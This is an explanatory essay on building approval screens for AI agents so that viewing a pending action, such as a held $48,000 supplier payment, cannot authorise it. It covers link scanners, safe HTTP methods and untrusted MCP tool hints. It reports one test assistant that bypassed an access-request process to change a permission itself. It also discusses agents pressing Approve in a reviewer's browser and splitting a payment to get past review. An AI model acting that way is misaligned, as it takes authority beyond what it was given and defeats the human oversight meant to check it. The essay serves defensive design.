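# Designing approval screens so that reviewing an AI agent's action cannot authorise it

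## What a review screen is and why looking can have effects

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a command shell, a mailbox or a payment system. Agents take many steps without asking anyone, but a developer can make an agent stop before a step that could do damage so that a person can decide whether to allow it. That person, the reviewer, uses a review screen, which is a web page, message or dialog box that describes the step and lets the reviewer approve or refuse it.

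A review screen depends on the reviewer being able to look at an action before deciding whether to approve it. Software does not guarantee that order. On many computers, a double click can open a document or start a program, and opening a web address can either display a payment's details or release the payment. Security researchers worked on versions of this problem decades before anyone built AI agents, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

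### How a system holds an action

To use a payment system or a mailbox, the language model inside an agent produces a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to use. Other software reads that text and carries out the action. A review takes place after the model produces the tool call and before the software acts on it.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes how a run pauses for approval. When the model emits a tool call, the software running the agent checks whether the developer has marked the tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition. The guide's sample email tool, for example, needs approval only when the subject line contains the word "refund". If the call needs approval and has no decision yet, the run pauses and returns an entry with the agent's name, the tool's name and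 the arguments. An application shows this entry to a person, then calls one function to approve the call or another to reject it, and the run resumes where it stopped.

An application can save the state of an agent's run to a database while it waits for approval, then reload it later in a different process. Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its network, documents an approval gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. A pending action, meaning a step that the agent has proposed and the system is holding until someone decides on it, is therefore a stored record for most of the time it is pending. The difficulty in keeping review harmless lies in the links, pages, logins and logs between that record and the person reading it.

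Displaying a request can approve it, because the approve function runs whenever the application calls it, for whatever reason. A short sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* prints a notice that cancelling an order requires approval, then approves the cancellation on the next line. The sample is meant to show how the functions fit together, but a developer who replaced the printed notice with a web page and kept the rest would have a screen that approves a request by displaying it. The longer sample in the *Human-in-the-loop* guide puts a question between the notice and the approval and treats every answer except "y" or "yes" as a refusal, so a reviewer who presses Enter by reflex refuses the request.

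The executor is the part of the system that carries out an approved action and holds the credentials for doing so. It can be the agent's own process, but Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who builds AI assistants for companies, argues in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* that the two should be separate. In his design, a separate service holds the credential and the agent never sees it. The service takes the details of the job from the approved record and ignores what the agent writes about it. His reason is an incident in testing, when a tester mentioned to an assistant whose job was to file access requests that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked it, within seconds the assistant had skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself.

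### A payment to a supplier

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The agent submits a $48,000 payment to a supplier the company has used for years. The supplier's bank details have just changed, after an email gave a new account number. The system holds the payment and sends a finance manager a request to review it.

Agents similar to the one in the example are already in use. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in Business Central, the company's accounting software, that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the figures from the attached PDF files and drafts purchase invoices for a human supervisor to check. Unlike the agent in the example, it does not ask to send the money. When it creates a record for a new vendor, the record starts out blocked. Companies usually approve a vendor's bank account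 by telephoning the vendor's finance department, and in many places an audit requires the call. A supervisor can open the new record, read it and fill in what is missing without authorising the next step, because the vendor stays blocked until someone changes the field that blocks it.

A changed account for an old supplier deserves as much suspicion as a new supplier. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. CyberScoop, citing the FBI's annual report, says wire transfers made up the bulk of those losses. The manager therefore has good reason to examine the invoice, the email, and the old and new account numbers closely. If the request is fraudulent, a criminal wrote some of the material the manager will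 open to check it.

### Authority that nobody selects

Authority is the ability to make a given thing happen in a system. The finance manager has authority to release payments, while the agent, if set up well, has authority only to propose them. A side effect is a change that an operation causes besides returning information. Displaying the supplier's old account number need not have any side effects. Opening an email often has a small one, because the mail program marks the message as read. A system can also make sending $48,000 a side effect of an operation that looks like reading.

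How much damage such an operation can do depends on whose authority it runs with. On a review screen that is usually the reviewer's, though the reviewer does not choose this. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is on the list. Unix file permissions work this way. A program opening a file presents no credential for that file; the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The permissions therefore apply to whatever a logged-in person's software does, including things the person never asked for.

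Web logins have the same property. A site recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, a small record that the browser keeps and sends back with each request. *Cookies* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force's current draft of the standard, explains that another site can cause the browser to send a request, for instance through a redirect or a form. The browser attaches the destination's cookies, even though the other site cannot read them, so the request looks like an instruction from the destination's own customer. The draft traces the weakness to a split between the address, which designates what to act on, and the cookie, which supplies the permission. An attacker can therefore choose the address and rely on the victim's browser to attach the cookie.

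Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The staff also wanted it to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

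Hardy was interested in how hard it was to say where the mistake lay. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the staff later gave the compiler a permission for an unrelated purpose. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one and users sometimes had good reason to write into other directories. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who names an output file must also supply the right to write there.

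The accounts agent fits this description. It works with the company's access and reads mail from strangers. Anyone who sends it a convincing email about a fake new bank account is attempting what the Tymshare user did with the compiler. Human approval defends against this, but the review screen introduces another deputy, the manager's browser. The browser is logged in to an account that can release payments, and it has to display material that the agent selected and that a fraudster may have written. The approval step protects the company only if that material cannot make the browser misuse its login, as the email could make the agent misuse its access.

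### Viewing and executing

Ka-Ping Yee, who co-wrote the paper on capabilities while at Berkeley, had proposed ten principles for designing secure interaction in 2002. One of them, explicit authorization, concerns when a person's power passes to a program. Yee's *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) restates the principle as requiring an "explicit user action understood to imply granting" before this happens. The person has to act and to understand the act as granting something, and a click by itself meets only the first condition. A manager who opens a payment request to find out what is being requested has acted, but can hardly have understood opening it as granting something they had not yet read.

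The same article describes the closest precedent for the review-screen problem, which is email worms. Worms such as MyDoom, Netsky and Sobig spread because people opened executable attachments, and Yee thinks they would have spread even if the software had no bugs. On Windows and Mac OS, a double click both opened documents and launched applications. Documents were usually inert, but a launched application had complete access to the user's account, so people who meant only to read an attachment handed over control of the computer. Yee blames the interface for giving people no way to specify whether they wanted to view a file or execute it, so the computer acted without that information.

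Yee thought it a poor remedy to ask "do you really want to start this application?" at every double click, and looked instead for something people already do when they want to run a program. Mac users installed most applications by dragging them into the Applications folder, so a double click inside that folder could launch a program, while a double click anywhere else would only display the file. This would close the main route for worms in attachments while taking almost nothing away from users. Yee argues more broadly that software can often infer permission from ordinary acts, but the act in this case is one by which people express a wish to run something, and looking does not express that wish.

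Yee also calls the distinction between viewing and executing "rather blunt". It does not protect against a harmful program that the user installs on purpose, which would still run with full access to the user's account. Similarly, separating viewing from approval stops the manager from paying a request by accident, but the manager may still not notice that the account to be paid belongs to a thief.

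### The claim and three ways it fails

The designer must ensure that viewing a pending action neither counts as approving it nor causes harm by itself. A screen can meet one of these requirements without the other. For example, a page may require the reviewer to press an Approve button but still leak information while it loads. Or viewing the page may do no harm but create a log entry that somebody treats as approval.

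**The view triggers the action.** The manager opens a link in the notification to see what the payment is, and opening it releases the $48,000 before the manager can check the account number. As with the double click, the system wrongly infers approval, but here the inference happens on the server. Web requests that only ask to read are classed as "safe", but a developer can still make one release a payment. The error can also be further back, in code like OpenAI's short sample, where the program displays the request and then approves it without waiting for any input.

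**The page can leak information or lend the reviewer's authority.** Both can happen while the payment stays on hold. If the screen shows the supplier's email as its sender designed it, the email can include an image stored on the sender's server, and fetching that image leaks to a fraudster that someone has opened the message. It is worse if something on the page makes the manager's browser send a request to the payment system with the manager's login attached, because this lends the manager's authority to the request.

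The IETF draft suggests a partial remedy. A site can issue separate cookies for reading and writing, and tell the browser to withhold the writing cookie when a request comes from another site. Someone who follows a link from webmail can then see the page but has to log in again before changing anything. This would make the link in the finance manager's notification much safer, but it would not make the page itself safe, because the browser treats requests from within the page as the site's own and sends both cookies.

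An agent that operates the reviewer's own browser can press Approve directly. Vuppala observes that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click it. Microsoft gives its Payables Agent a separate user identity, so anyone who later reads the log can at least tell the agent's actions from the supervisor's.

**The view is later taken for consent.** In this case the link was harmless and opening the page changed nothing, but the log records that the manager opened the request at 10:14 and closed it a minute later. If the system has a rule that releases any payment a reviewer has seen and not refused by the evening, that entry causes the money to be sent. Even without such a rule, the entry can be misread. Another employee approves the payment, the real supplier complains months later that it never arrived, and an investigator takes "opened by finance manager" to mean that the manager agreed.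 Vuppala warns against this inference. He writes that an existing session is not a person confirming what they saw, and he wants the record of an approval to state what was on the screen and to cover only that. Repairing the browser or the link would not help, because the record is accurate and the mistake lies in how people later interpret it. Managers who know that opening a doubtful request may count as accepting it also have a reason to leave it unopened.

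## Deciding what looking at a pending action may change

Before anyone builds the approval page, its designer should write down what opening it may change. Many of the effects that make viewing a request count as deciding on it begin as conveniences. For example, a developer may have the page mark a request "in review" when somebody opens it, or give the reviewer an extra hour. Colleagues can check such features against a written rule. Web standards already contain most of one, but payments need a stricter rule.

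### Safe requests

Browsers and web servers exchange messages under the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). Each request begins with a method, a word that indicates the request's purpose. A GET request is for fetching a copy of a page, while a POST request sends the server data to process, such as a completed form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only". The client, meaning the browser or other program sending the request, neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of the method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server. The safe methods are GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE.

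A safe request can still change things. Most servers add a line to an access log after every request, and Fielding counts this as safe even though the log might one day fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement often charges the advertiser, and that request can be safe too. In both cases the client did not ask for the effect and "cannot be held accountable for it". In a 2002 discussion at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), Paul Prescod argued that an earlier version of this wording was about responsibility, and that anyone who offers a safe operation promises never to penalise the user for carrying it out. Under W3C's *Safe interactions*, retrieving a page creates no obligation, so it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card when someone follows it.

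If opening the request released the $48,000, the fault would lie with the owner of the page. Fielding requires owners to disable an unsafe action when a safe request reaches it, and gives the example of an address containing "page?do=delete". The finance manager would be blameless, but the company would still have lost the money. A rule for review screens therefore has to limit what opening a request can do, as well as assign responsibility for the result.

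Developers can confuse "safe" with "idempotent". A request is idempotent if sending it many times is intended to have the same effect as sending it once. Opening an invoice is both safe and idempotent. Deleting the invoice is idempotent, because repeating the request deletes nothing more, but it is not safe, because the first request destroys the invoice. If the connection fails before the server's answer arrives, the client can send an idempotent request again without doing the job twice. Idempotence does not make a view harmless, since a link that pays the supplier the first time someone opens it and does nothing afterwards is also idempotent.

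A review page may need to send the server a long query, such as one for every payment to a supplier over two years, grouped by account number. A GET request puts the details in the web address, which may have a length limit and often ends up in logs and bookmarks. Using POST moves them to the body of the request, but the POST method doesn't show other software that the request only reads data.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), published by the IETF in June 2026 as RFC 10008, fills this gap. It defines QUERY as a safe and idempotent request that carries its details in the body. According to InfoQ (2026), QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010. The server may still create a temporary address for the results, and Reschke and colleagues advise keeping sensitive parts of the question out of that address. If a page on another site tries to send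 a QUERY, the browser first checks that the receiving site allows it.

### The states of a payment

Suppose the accounts system gives each payment one of six states. A proposed payment is waiting for a decision. An approved payment may run, but the executor has not started it. A refused payment cannot run, and neither can an expired one, whose time limit passed before anyone decided or before the executor started it. A running payment is being sent to the bank. A payment is done once the executor has recorded the bank's response, whether or not the transfer succeeded.

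Each cell below gives the state that follows an event. A dash means the system rejects the event and leaves the payment unchanged.

| Current state | Someone views it | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses | Time limit passes | Executor starts | Executor finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | Approved | Refused | Expired | – | – |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Refused | Expired | Running | – |
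| Refused | Refused | – | Refused | – | – | – |
| Expired | Expired | – | – | – | – | – |
| Running | Running | – | – | – | – | Done |
| Done | Done | – | – | – | – | – |

Every entry in the "Someone views it" column is the same as the current state. If δ(s, e) is the state that follows event e in state s, then δ(s, view) must equal s for all six states. Approving twice has the same effect as approving once, so a reviewer whose connection drops can safely press the button again. Refusing an approved payment withdraws the approval if the executor has not yet started.

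The table does not cover every case, because a view could leave a payment in the proposed state and still affect which state it moves to next. It might change the deadline, the number of approvals needed or the list of people who may approve. A stronger test is to replay the payment's full history without the views, keeping each decision at its original time. The payment must end in the same state, with the same amount going to the same account.

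The evening-release rule described earlier fails this test, because the payment would have stayed on hold if no one had viewed it. The test allows looking to influence the manager, since a review is meant to inform the decision, but looking may affect the payment only through a decision.

### Writing the rule

For the accounts department, the rule could be as short as this. Opening, reloading or closing a payment request may:

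- add an entry to the access log;
- update traffic statistics or store a temporary copy of the page;
- clear the "unread" mark in that reviewer's own list.

It may not:

- start the payment or any part of it;
- change the payment's state or count towards the approvals it needs;
- move the deadline in either direction;
- send a message to the supplier, the bank or anyone else outside the company;
- notify the agent that someone has looked.

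If each viewing gave a busy manager an extra hour to decide, any program that kept reloading the page could keep a doubtful payment pending long after it should have lapsed. If viewing triggered an automatic "your payment is under review" email and the supplier's new details were forged, the thief could learn that the request had reached a person and that it was time to send a reassuring follow-up. Telling the agent about a viewing is also risky, because it can act on what it learns. If it knew that the manager had closed the request without deciding, it could send reminders or propose the payment again in smaller amounts.

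An older formulation covers much of the same ground. In another message to a W3C list, Larry Masinter quoted a proposed principle that safe methods should be used for reading, querying and viewing, and never for operations such as "tell, buy, agree". A developer is unlikely to overlook "buy" on a payment screen, but "tell" also means that viewing the action must not send the email to the supplier, and "agree" means that viewing it must not count as approval. Masinter was not persuaded that the principle described the web, since whether a GET was safe depended on the server.

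Charges to the company itself are less clear-cut. Suppose the page uses a paid service to look up who owns the new bank account. As with the advertisement, the manager is not responsible for the fee, but every reload costs money and sends the account number to an outside firm. The system can avoid repeating both by running the check once, when the agent proposes the payment, and showing the stored answer.

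### Logs, locks and proof of reading

A log entry is itself a change, so one could object that no view is ever harmless. Web developers argued about this in 2007. Mark Baker argued that logging GET requests does not make them unsafe, because GET is safe by definition even if a particular implementation is not. Adam van den Hoven (2007) replied that the request under discussion existed only to write a log record, so logging was its purpose, not a side effect of how the server worked.

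Both arguments can apply to a review screen. The server can add a log entry while serving the page without breaking the rule, as long as no part of the system uses the log to decide what happens to a payment. A request whose purpose is to record something is a write, however small the record, and should not run just because a page has opened. Removing the log altogether would do more harm than good. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance on a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, reports that many implementations log little or nothing, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

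Locks are harder to accommodate. Some systems lock a record for the first person who opens it, so that two people cannot edit it at once. On a review screen, such a lock could prevent another reviewer from refusing the action. If a manager opened a payment and went to lunch, a colleague who had phoned the supplier and learned that the new account was false could not refuse the payment.

HTTP's extensions for shared editing make locking a separate request. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, classes LOCK as neither safe nor idempotent. CHECKOUT, which prepares a document under version control for editing, is idempotent but not safe. A review screen can likewise separate claiming an action from viewing it by offering an "I'm handling this" button. The claim should lapse automatically and never prevent a colleague from refusing the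 payment.

Most review screens do not need a lock, because reviewers read the request and do not edit it. The server can tag each version of the record, let everyone view it, and accept a decision only if the reviewer's tag is still current. Fielding describes this technique for preventing accidental overwrites. A second reviewer who decides too late sees that the record has changed and can reconsider.

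Requiring proof of reading conflicts more directly with the rule. A company may refuse to accept an approval unless the reviewer has opened the invoice and the supplier's email. The simplest implementation enables the Approve button once both files have loaded, but then opening the files changes what can happen next. The harm is limited, since somebody still has to press the button. The evidence is weak, though, because the server can record only that it sent two files to a browser. A program that fetches every link on the page would also pass the check.

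The company can instead ask the manager to confirm, as part of the approval, that they have read the file. For example, the manager might type the last four digits of the new account number, which the browser would send with the decision. This shows little more than that the manager found the number, but they did supply it deliberately. The rule conflicts with any requirement that opening the file itself count as proof of reading. A company bound by such a requirement needs a written exception under which opening a file may allow the manager to approve the action but may never count as the approval.

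### Why a label is not a guarantee

GET is only a label that a developer chooses, and the tools that agents use can carry similar labels. Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced as open source in November 2024, an agent's software connects to servers that offer tools. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March sets out four optional hints that a server can attach to each tool:

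| Hint | What it declares if true | Value assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy as well as add | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

If a tool's author supplies no hints, each hint defaults to its most cautious value. A client (the software that connects the agent to the server) might skip its confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only and show a warning before one marked destructive. But a dishonest author can attach the read-only hint to a tool that deletes files. While the project was designing the hints, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The project decided to call every label a hint and let each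 client decide how much weight to give it.

The current specification, announced on the project's blog on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), still requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). It also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny tool calls and that clients show a tool's inputs before calling it. Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, extends the warning to a tool's title, so a review screen that displays "Check supplier details" may be repeating a false description.

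Trusting the server is not enough either, because it can change after installation. According to the March Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious server to extract WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agency also warns that, even without an attacker, a trusted server can often gain new abilities without anyone approving the change.

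An accurate label can also be too narrow. A tool that fetches a web page may modify nothing, so its author can correctly give it the read-only hint, but the address it fetches can reveal the payment's details to whoever runs the site. The open-world hint is meant to flag that kind of contact. A developer who relies on the read-only hint alone could build an approval screen that leaves the payment unchanged but still breaks the ban on messages to outsiders.

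The Model Context Protocol post separates hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. A safeguard that would fail if a label were false should be enforced through access permissions or the environment where the tool runs. In the accounts department, the program that builds the review page should therefore use an account that can read payments but not change them, and run on a network that blocks outside connections. A mislabelled tool or careless line of code that might have made a transfer would then produce an error. The program also needs to write to the access log, but its permission should only allow it to add lines to that log, unlike the broad permission that the Tymshare compiler held.

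## Sending notices and links that can be opened without deciding

Software often opens a request before the reviewer does. The finance manager receives an email with a link to the $48,000 payment request, and a mail filter may follow the link to check for malware before the manager reads the message. If the notice goes to a chat channel, the chat program may fetch the link to show a preview. Browsers sometimes load links early to save time, and an AI assistant may open them while summarising an inbox. If opening the link approves the payment, any of these programs can release the money.

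### How a request reaches the reviewer

Products for building agents can usually send approval requests through messaging services a company already uses. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, a manual page for one such product, lists nine channels, including Slack, Microsoft Teams, Gmail and WhatsApp. A request can include the tool's name and the values the agent chose, and can go to someone other than the person talking to the agent.

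The system has to send notices even if it has a dashboard of pending requests, which looks safer because reviewers go there on purpose. A manager who doesn't know that a payment is waiting has no reason to check the dashboard, and the notice normally contains a link.

In some designs, opening that link approves or rejects the action. *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tutorial, shows how to build a job that pauses and emails one web address for approving and another for rejecting. Anyone can send a GET request to either address without logging in. When a request reaches the approve address, the job resumes and the program records the task as approved by the email address that the developer entered during setup, even if a mail filter sent the request.

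Security teams use emailed links for decisions too. Google Cloud's *Assign approval links in actions* gives the example of a security firm that wants to quarantine an infected computer at a customer's site. The firm emails the customer's IT manager one link to approve the quarantine and another to decline it.

### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, web developers learned that software that opens links automatically can cause harm. On May 4, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program meant to make browsing faster. It fetched pages linked from the one the user was reading, so that they would be ready if the user clicked.

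In the same week the Chicago company 37signals launched Backpack, a web application for organising personal information. On Thursday a few customers reported that their Backpack pages were "disappearing". According to the company's own account, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), the staff were stumped until they traced the losses to Google's program. Backpack used ordinary links for deleting pages, and the accelerator followed them like any others. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that customers of Basecamp, another 37signals product, had also complained of deletions. Jason Fried, the company's president, told Hicks that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of working out the cause.

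Clicking a delete link normally ran a script in the page that opened a box asking whether the user was sure. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, without a click, so the script did not run and the server received what looked like a confirmed deletion.

Requiring a login did not help either. Developers were used to search engines' crawlers, which follow every link they find but cannot get past a login page. But the accelerator worked alongside the user's own browser, so it saw the pages a logged-in customer saw and made its requests as that customer, though it skipped pages on encrypted HTTPS connections.

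Other people had similar trouble. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks that he could no longer use his web-based email because the accelerator seemed to follow the sign-out link as soon as he signed in. A commenter on the 37signals post blamed the accelerator for deleting important sales leads from a company database. Some developers could not reproduce the deletions, and a few found that the program fetched a link only after the mouse had rested on it. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, offered a partial explanation. The accelerator ignored links with a question mark in the address because Google assumed that a link that deleted something would have one. Mayer acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong and said Google would redesign the program if it was.

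Developers then argued about whose fault it was. Ryan Tomayko and Mark Nottingham blamed the applications, because the HTTP standard reserved GET for retrieval and Google had followed it. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard of the time said only that GET "should not" do anything else. He argued that many developers had thought a login justified an exception, and that Google had released its program without looking at how people built websites. Bicking likewise complained of people who cared more about HTTP than about "The Web That We Have". Fried conceded that deletions should technically use buttons but thought Google ought to allow for the many sites that broke the rule. Tomayko agreed that Google should add a check for common misuses of GET.

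Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first defended delete links behind a login, quoting the standards body's definition of "should not", which allows exceptions for valid reasons. He changed his mind within a day, after readers pointed out that, even without the accelerator, a malicious page could make a logged-in visitor's browser follow such links, a "confused deputy" attack. He decided that developers who had not considered this attack had not thought hard enough to claim the exception. By the end of the evening he had also learned that switching to POST does not stop this kind of attack.

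Tomayko and Nottingham had the stronger argument about the standard, whose current version makes the page's owner responsible. But customers lost their pages regardless of who was to blame, and only 37signals could have made the links harmless to every program that might follow them.

Blocking the accelerator was a weaker remedy. The 37signals block relied on a line that the program added to its advance requests to identify them. Google stopped offering downloads within days, citing a lack of capacity (MediaPost, *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator*, 2005). In October, a message to a WordPress developers' list warned that the new version no longer identified its requests (inforequest, *Google Web Accelerator*, 2005). A server that looked for the old line would let them through.

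### Mail scanners that approve requests

People chose to install Web Accelerator, but a reviewer may not know that a mail scanner exists, because the company's IT department runs it. According to UCO's *Email*, a university help page, Microsoft's Safe Links scans and rewrites web addresses in incoming messages and checks them again when somebody clicks. The sender of an approval request usually cannot control any of this.

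In a 2018 Microsoft Tech Community thread, *ATP Safe Links are automatically unsubscribing users from email lists*, an administrator described people losing their subscriptions because the scanner had opened the unsubscribe links. One reply repeated the 2005 argument and told him to complain to the lists. He answered that some were old academic lists that nobody maintained. He accepted that Microsoft was not at fault, but his users blamed his department for turning the feature on.

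A scanner can also undo a security measure. Auth0, which provides login systems, blocks an account after repeated failed logins and emails its owner a link to unblock it. According to Auth0's *Brute-Force Unblock Link in Emails Consumed by Security Scanners* (2024), some owners clicked the link and got an error because it could be used only once. A scanner had already opened the link and unblocked their accounts.

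*Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks*, a ticket in the public issue tracker of the software company Atlassian, reports that scanners have also approved and declined requests, with no person involved, by opening the Approve and Decline links in emails to approvers. This happened when the administrator had chosen the setting "Approvers can use 'Approve' and 'Decline' buttons without being signed in". The fixes proposed in the ticket are a confirmation page, a further button after the first click, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.

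The ticket lists two workarounds to use in the meantime, both changes to that setting. An administrator can keep the buttons in the email but require approvers to sign in before using them, or remove the buttons so that approvers have to open the request, sign in and decide there. The second is safer for the accounts department because nothing in the email can then approve or reject a request.

n8n's developers tried to recognise the scanners instead. Their fix, GitHub's *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit* (2025), makes the server ignore a visit to an approval link if the visitor's user agent looks like a bot's. The user agent is a line of text in which a program identifies itself, and the developers' test uses the one belonging to Google's search crawler. A scanner that gives the user agent of an ordinary browser would pass the check, and the link would still record a decision.

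It makes sense for scanners not to identify themselves, since a criminal could show a harmless page to any visitor that did. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) states that a sender has no mechanical way to tell an automatic request from one made by a person.

### When the scanner sends the POST as well

For years, developers kept scanners from triggering actions by having the link open a page with a GET request, then having the page send a POST to complete the action. Scanners followed links, but by convention they did not send POSTs, because a POST is expected to change something.

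The developer Bert Hubert found that requiring a POST no longer stopped a link scanner from completing a sign-in. His article *Shifting Cyber Norms*, on berthub.eu, describes a site he built that lets people follow the work of the Dutch parliament. Users signed in without a password, through a link that worked once. Opening the link loaded a page whose script sent a POST to finish the sign-in. One user kept being told that the link had already been used. The server's log showed a POST from a Microsoft address, under a false user agent, shortly before the user's own attempt failed. Microsoft's scanner had opened the link and run the page's script, which sent the POST.

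Hubert admits that one could say his site had attached a side effect to a GET after all, since Microsoft made a GET request and his own page turned it into a POST. That seems right to me, and it gives a usable rule for approval pages: no script may submit a decision when the page loads. As far as Hubert could tell, the scanner did not yet press buttons, though he expected that it eventually would.

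He advises other sites to let people complete a sign-up or confirmation more than once, since the earlier ones may have been fake. He advises against CAPTCHAs, which annoy users and may lead Microsoft to treat the sender as suspicious. Accepting repeats works for confirming an email address, because the first confirmation has little effect and a second does no harm. It does not work for approving a payment, because the executor may have acted on the fake answer before the manager gives the real one.

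### Ten links and one decision

Suppose the accounts department emails five approvers about the held payment to avoid delays, and the first answer decides. Each email contains an Approve link and a Decline link, and opening either one records the decision. The company's scanner opens all ten links as the messages arrive.

If the scanner opens the links in each message from top to bottom and Approve comes first, as it does in the AWS tutorial, the first of the ten requests approves the payment and the other nine have no effect. If it opens the links in random order, five of the ten are approvals, so the first one opened has an even chance of approving the payment. Neither result depends on whether the supplier's new account is genuine.

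Requiring all five people to approve helps less than it seems to. If each person's first answer counts and the scanner picks at random which of the two links in each message to open first, all five answers will be approvals one time in 32. But if the upper link is the one that approves and the scanner always opens it first, every request will be recorded as approved by five people who made no decision.

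When the approvers read their email, the links no longer work. An investigator might notice that the decision came within seconds of the email's delivery, but the money could be gone by then. A scanner that opened Decline first would do less damage, but it would also refuse every legitimate payment, and suppliers would go unpaid until somebody found the cause.

The first-answer rule is common, and it prevents two people from giving conflicting orders. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* documents it for the company's automation software, where the first response resumes the job and the system rejects any later ones. The rule is not itself the mistake, but it depends on each response coming from a person.

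### A link that only displays

A safer notice contains one link, which identifies the request and says nothing about the decision. The sequence for the finance manager would be:

1. The manager opens the link. The server shows a sign-in page and changes nothing.
2. The manager signs in, and the server displays the payment as it now stands.
3. The manager presses Approve or Refuse, and the browser sends the choice in a POST request.
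4. The server checks that this person may decide on this payment and that the payment is still waiting for a decision. If either check fails, it leaves the payment alone and explains why.

New Relic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes a product that sends a single link by email, Slack or Teams. Opening the link takes the person to the paused job, after a sign-in if necessary, where a box lists the available answers. The job stays paused until the person selects one. Someone who closes the box by mistake can still answer from the job's history page.

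The table shows what happens under five designs when a scanner or prefetcher opens the link automatically. We assume that the scanner has no login of its own, and that the prefetcher works inside the reviewer's logged-in browser, as Web Accelerator did, but does not run scripts.

| Design of the link | Scanner that only fetches | Scanner that runs scripts | Scanner that presses buttons | Prefetcher in the reviewer's browser |
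|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening it decides; no sign-in | Decides | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| Opening it decides; sign-in required | No effect | No effect | No effect | Decides |
| Script on the page decides; no sign-in | No effect | Decides | Decides | No effect |
| Button on the page; no sign-in | No effect | No effect | Decides | No effect |
| Button on the page; sign-in required | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

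ByteChef's *Human-in-the-Loop (Approval)*, the manual for another agent-building product, describes a design like the one in the fourth row. An emailed Approve link opens a form with that answer already selected, and the approver has to click Confirm. ByteChef gives link scanners and preview bots as the reason for this step. However, the form is anonymous, so the field for the approver's name stays empty. Anyone who is forwarded the email could approve the payment, and the record would not show who did.

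If the link contains the word "approve" and the server carries out the original request once the manager has signed in, signing in approves the payment. After sign-in, the server should always return the manager to the display page instead. The sign-in should not depend on another emailed link, since the scanner in Hubert's case completed that kind of sign-in.

An AI assistant that reads the manager's mail is hard to place in the table because the risk depends on how it opens links. If it fetches them from its own servers without a login, it is no more dangerous than a scanner. If it works in the manager's browser, it could open the page while the manager is signed in and press Approve. Proving that a person pressed the button takes further measures, which are part of designing the decision itself.

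Some protocols now restrict what AI software may do with links. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, requires the user's software to show the full address and get explicit consent before opening it, and forbids fetching it in advance. Agents must not send an address that already grants access to whoever opens it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification also provides a way to send a user to a web page, and Vercel, a web hosting company, explains that the software must not fetch even the page's metadata beforehand. These rules apply to links that arrive through the protocols, not to an approval link that an assistant finds in an ordinary email, so opening a link must not approve the action, whatever opens it.

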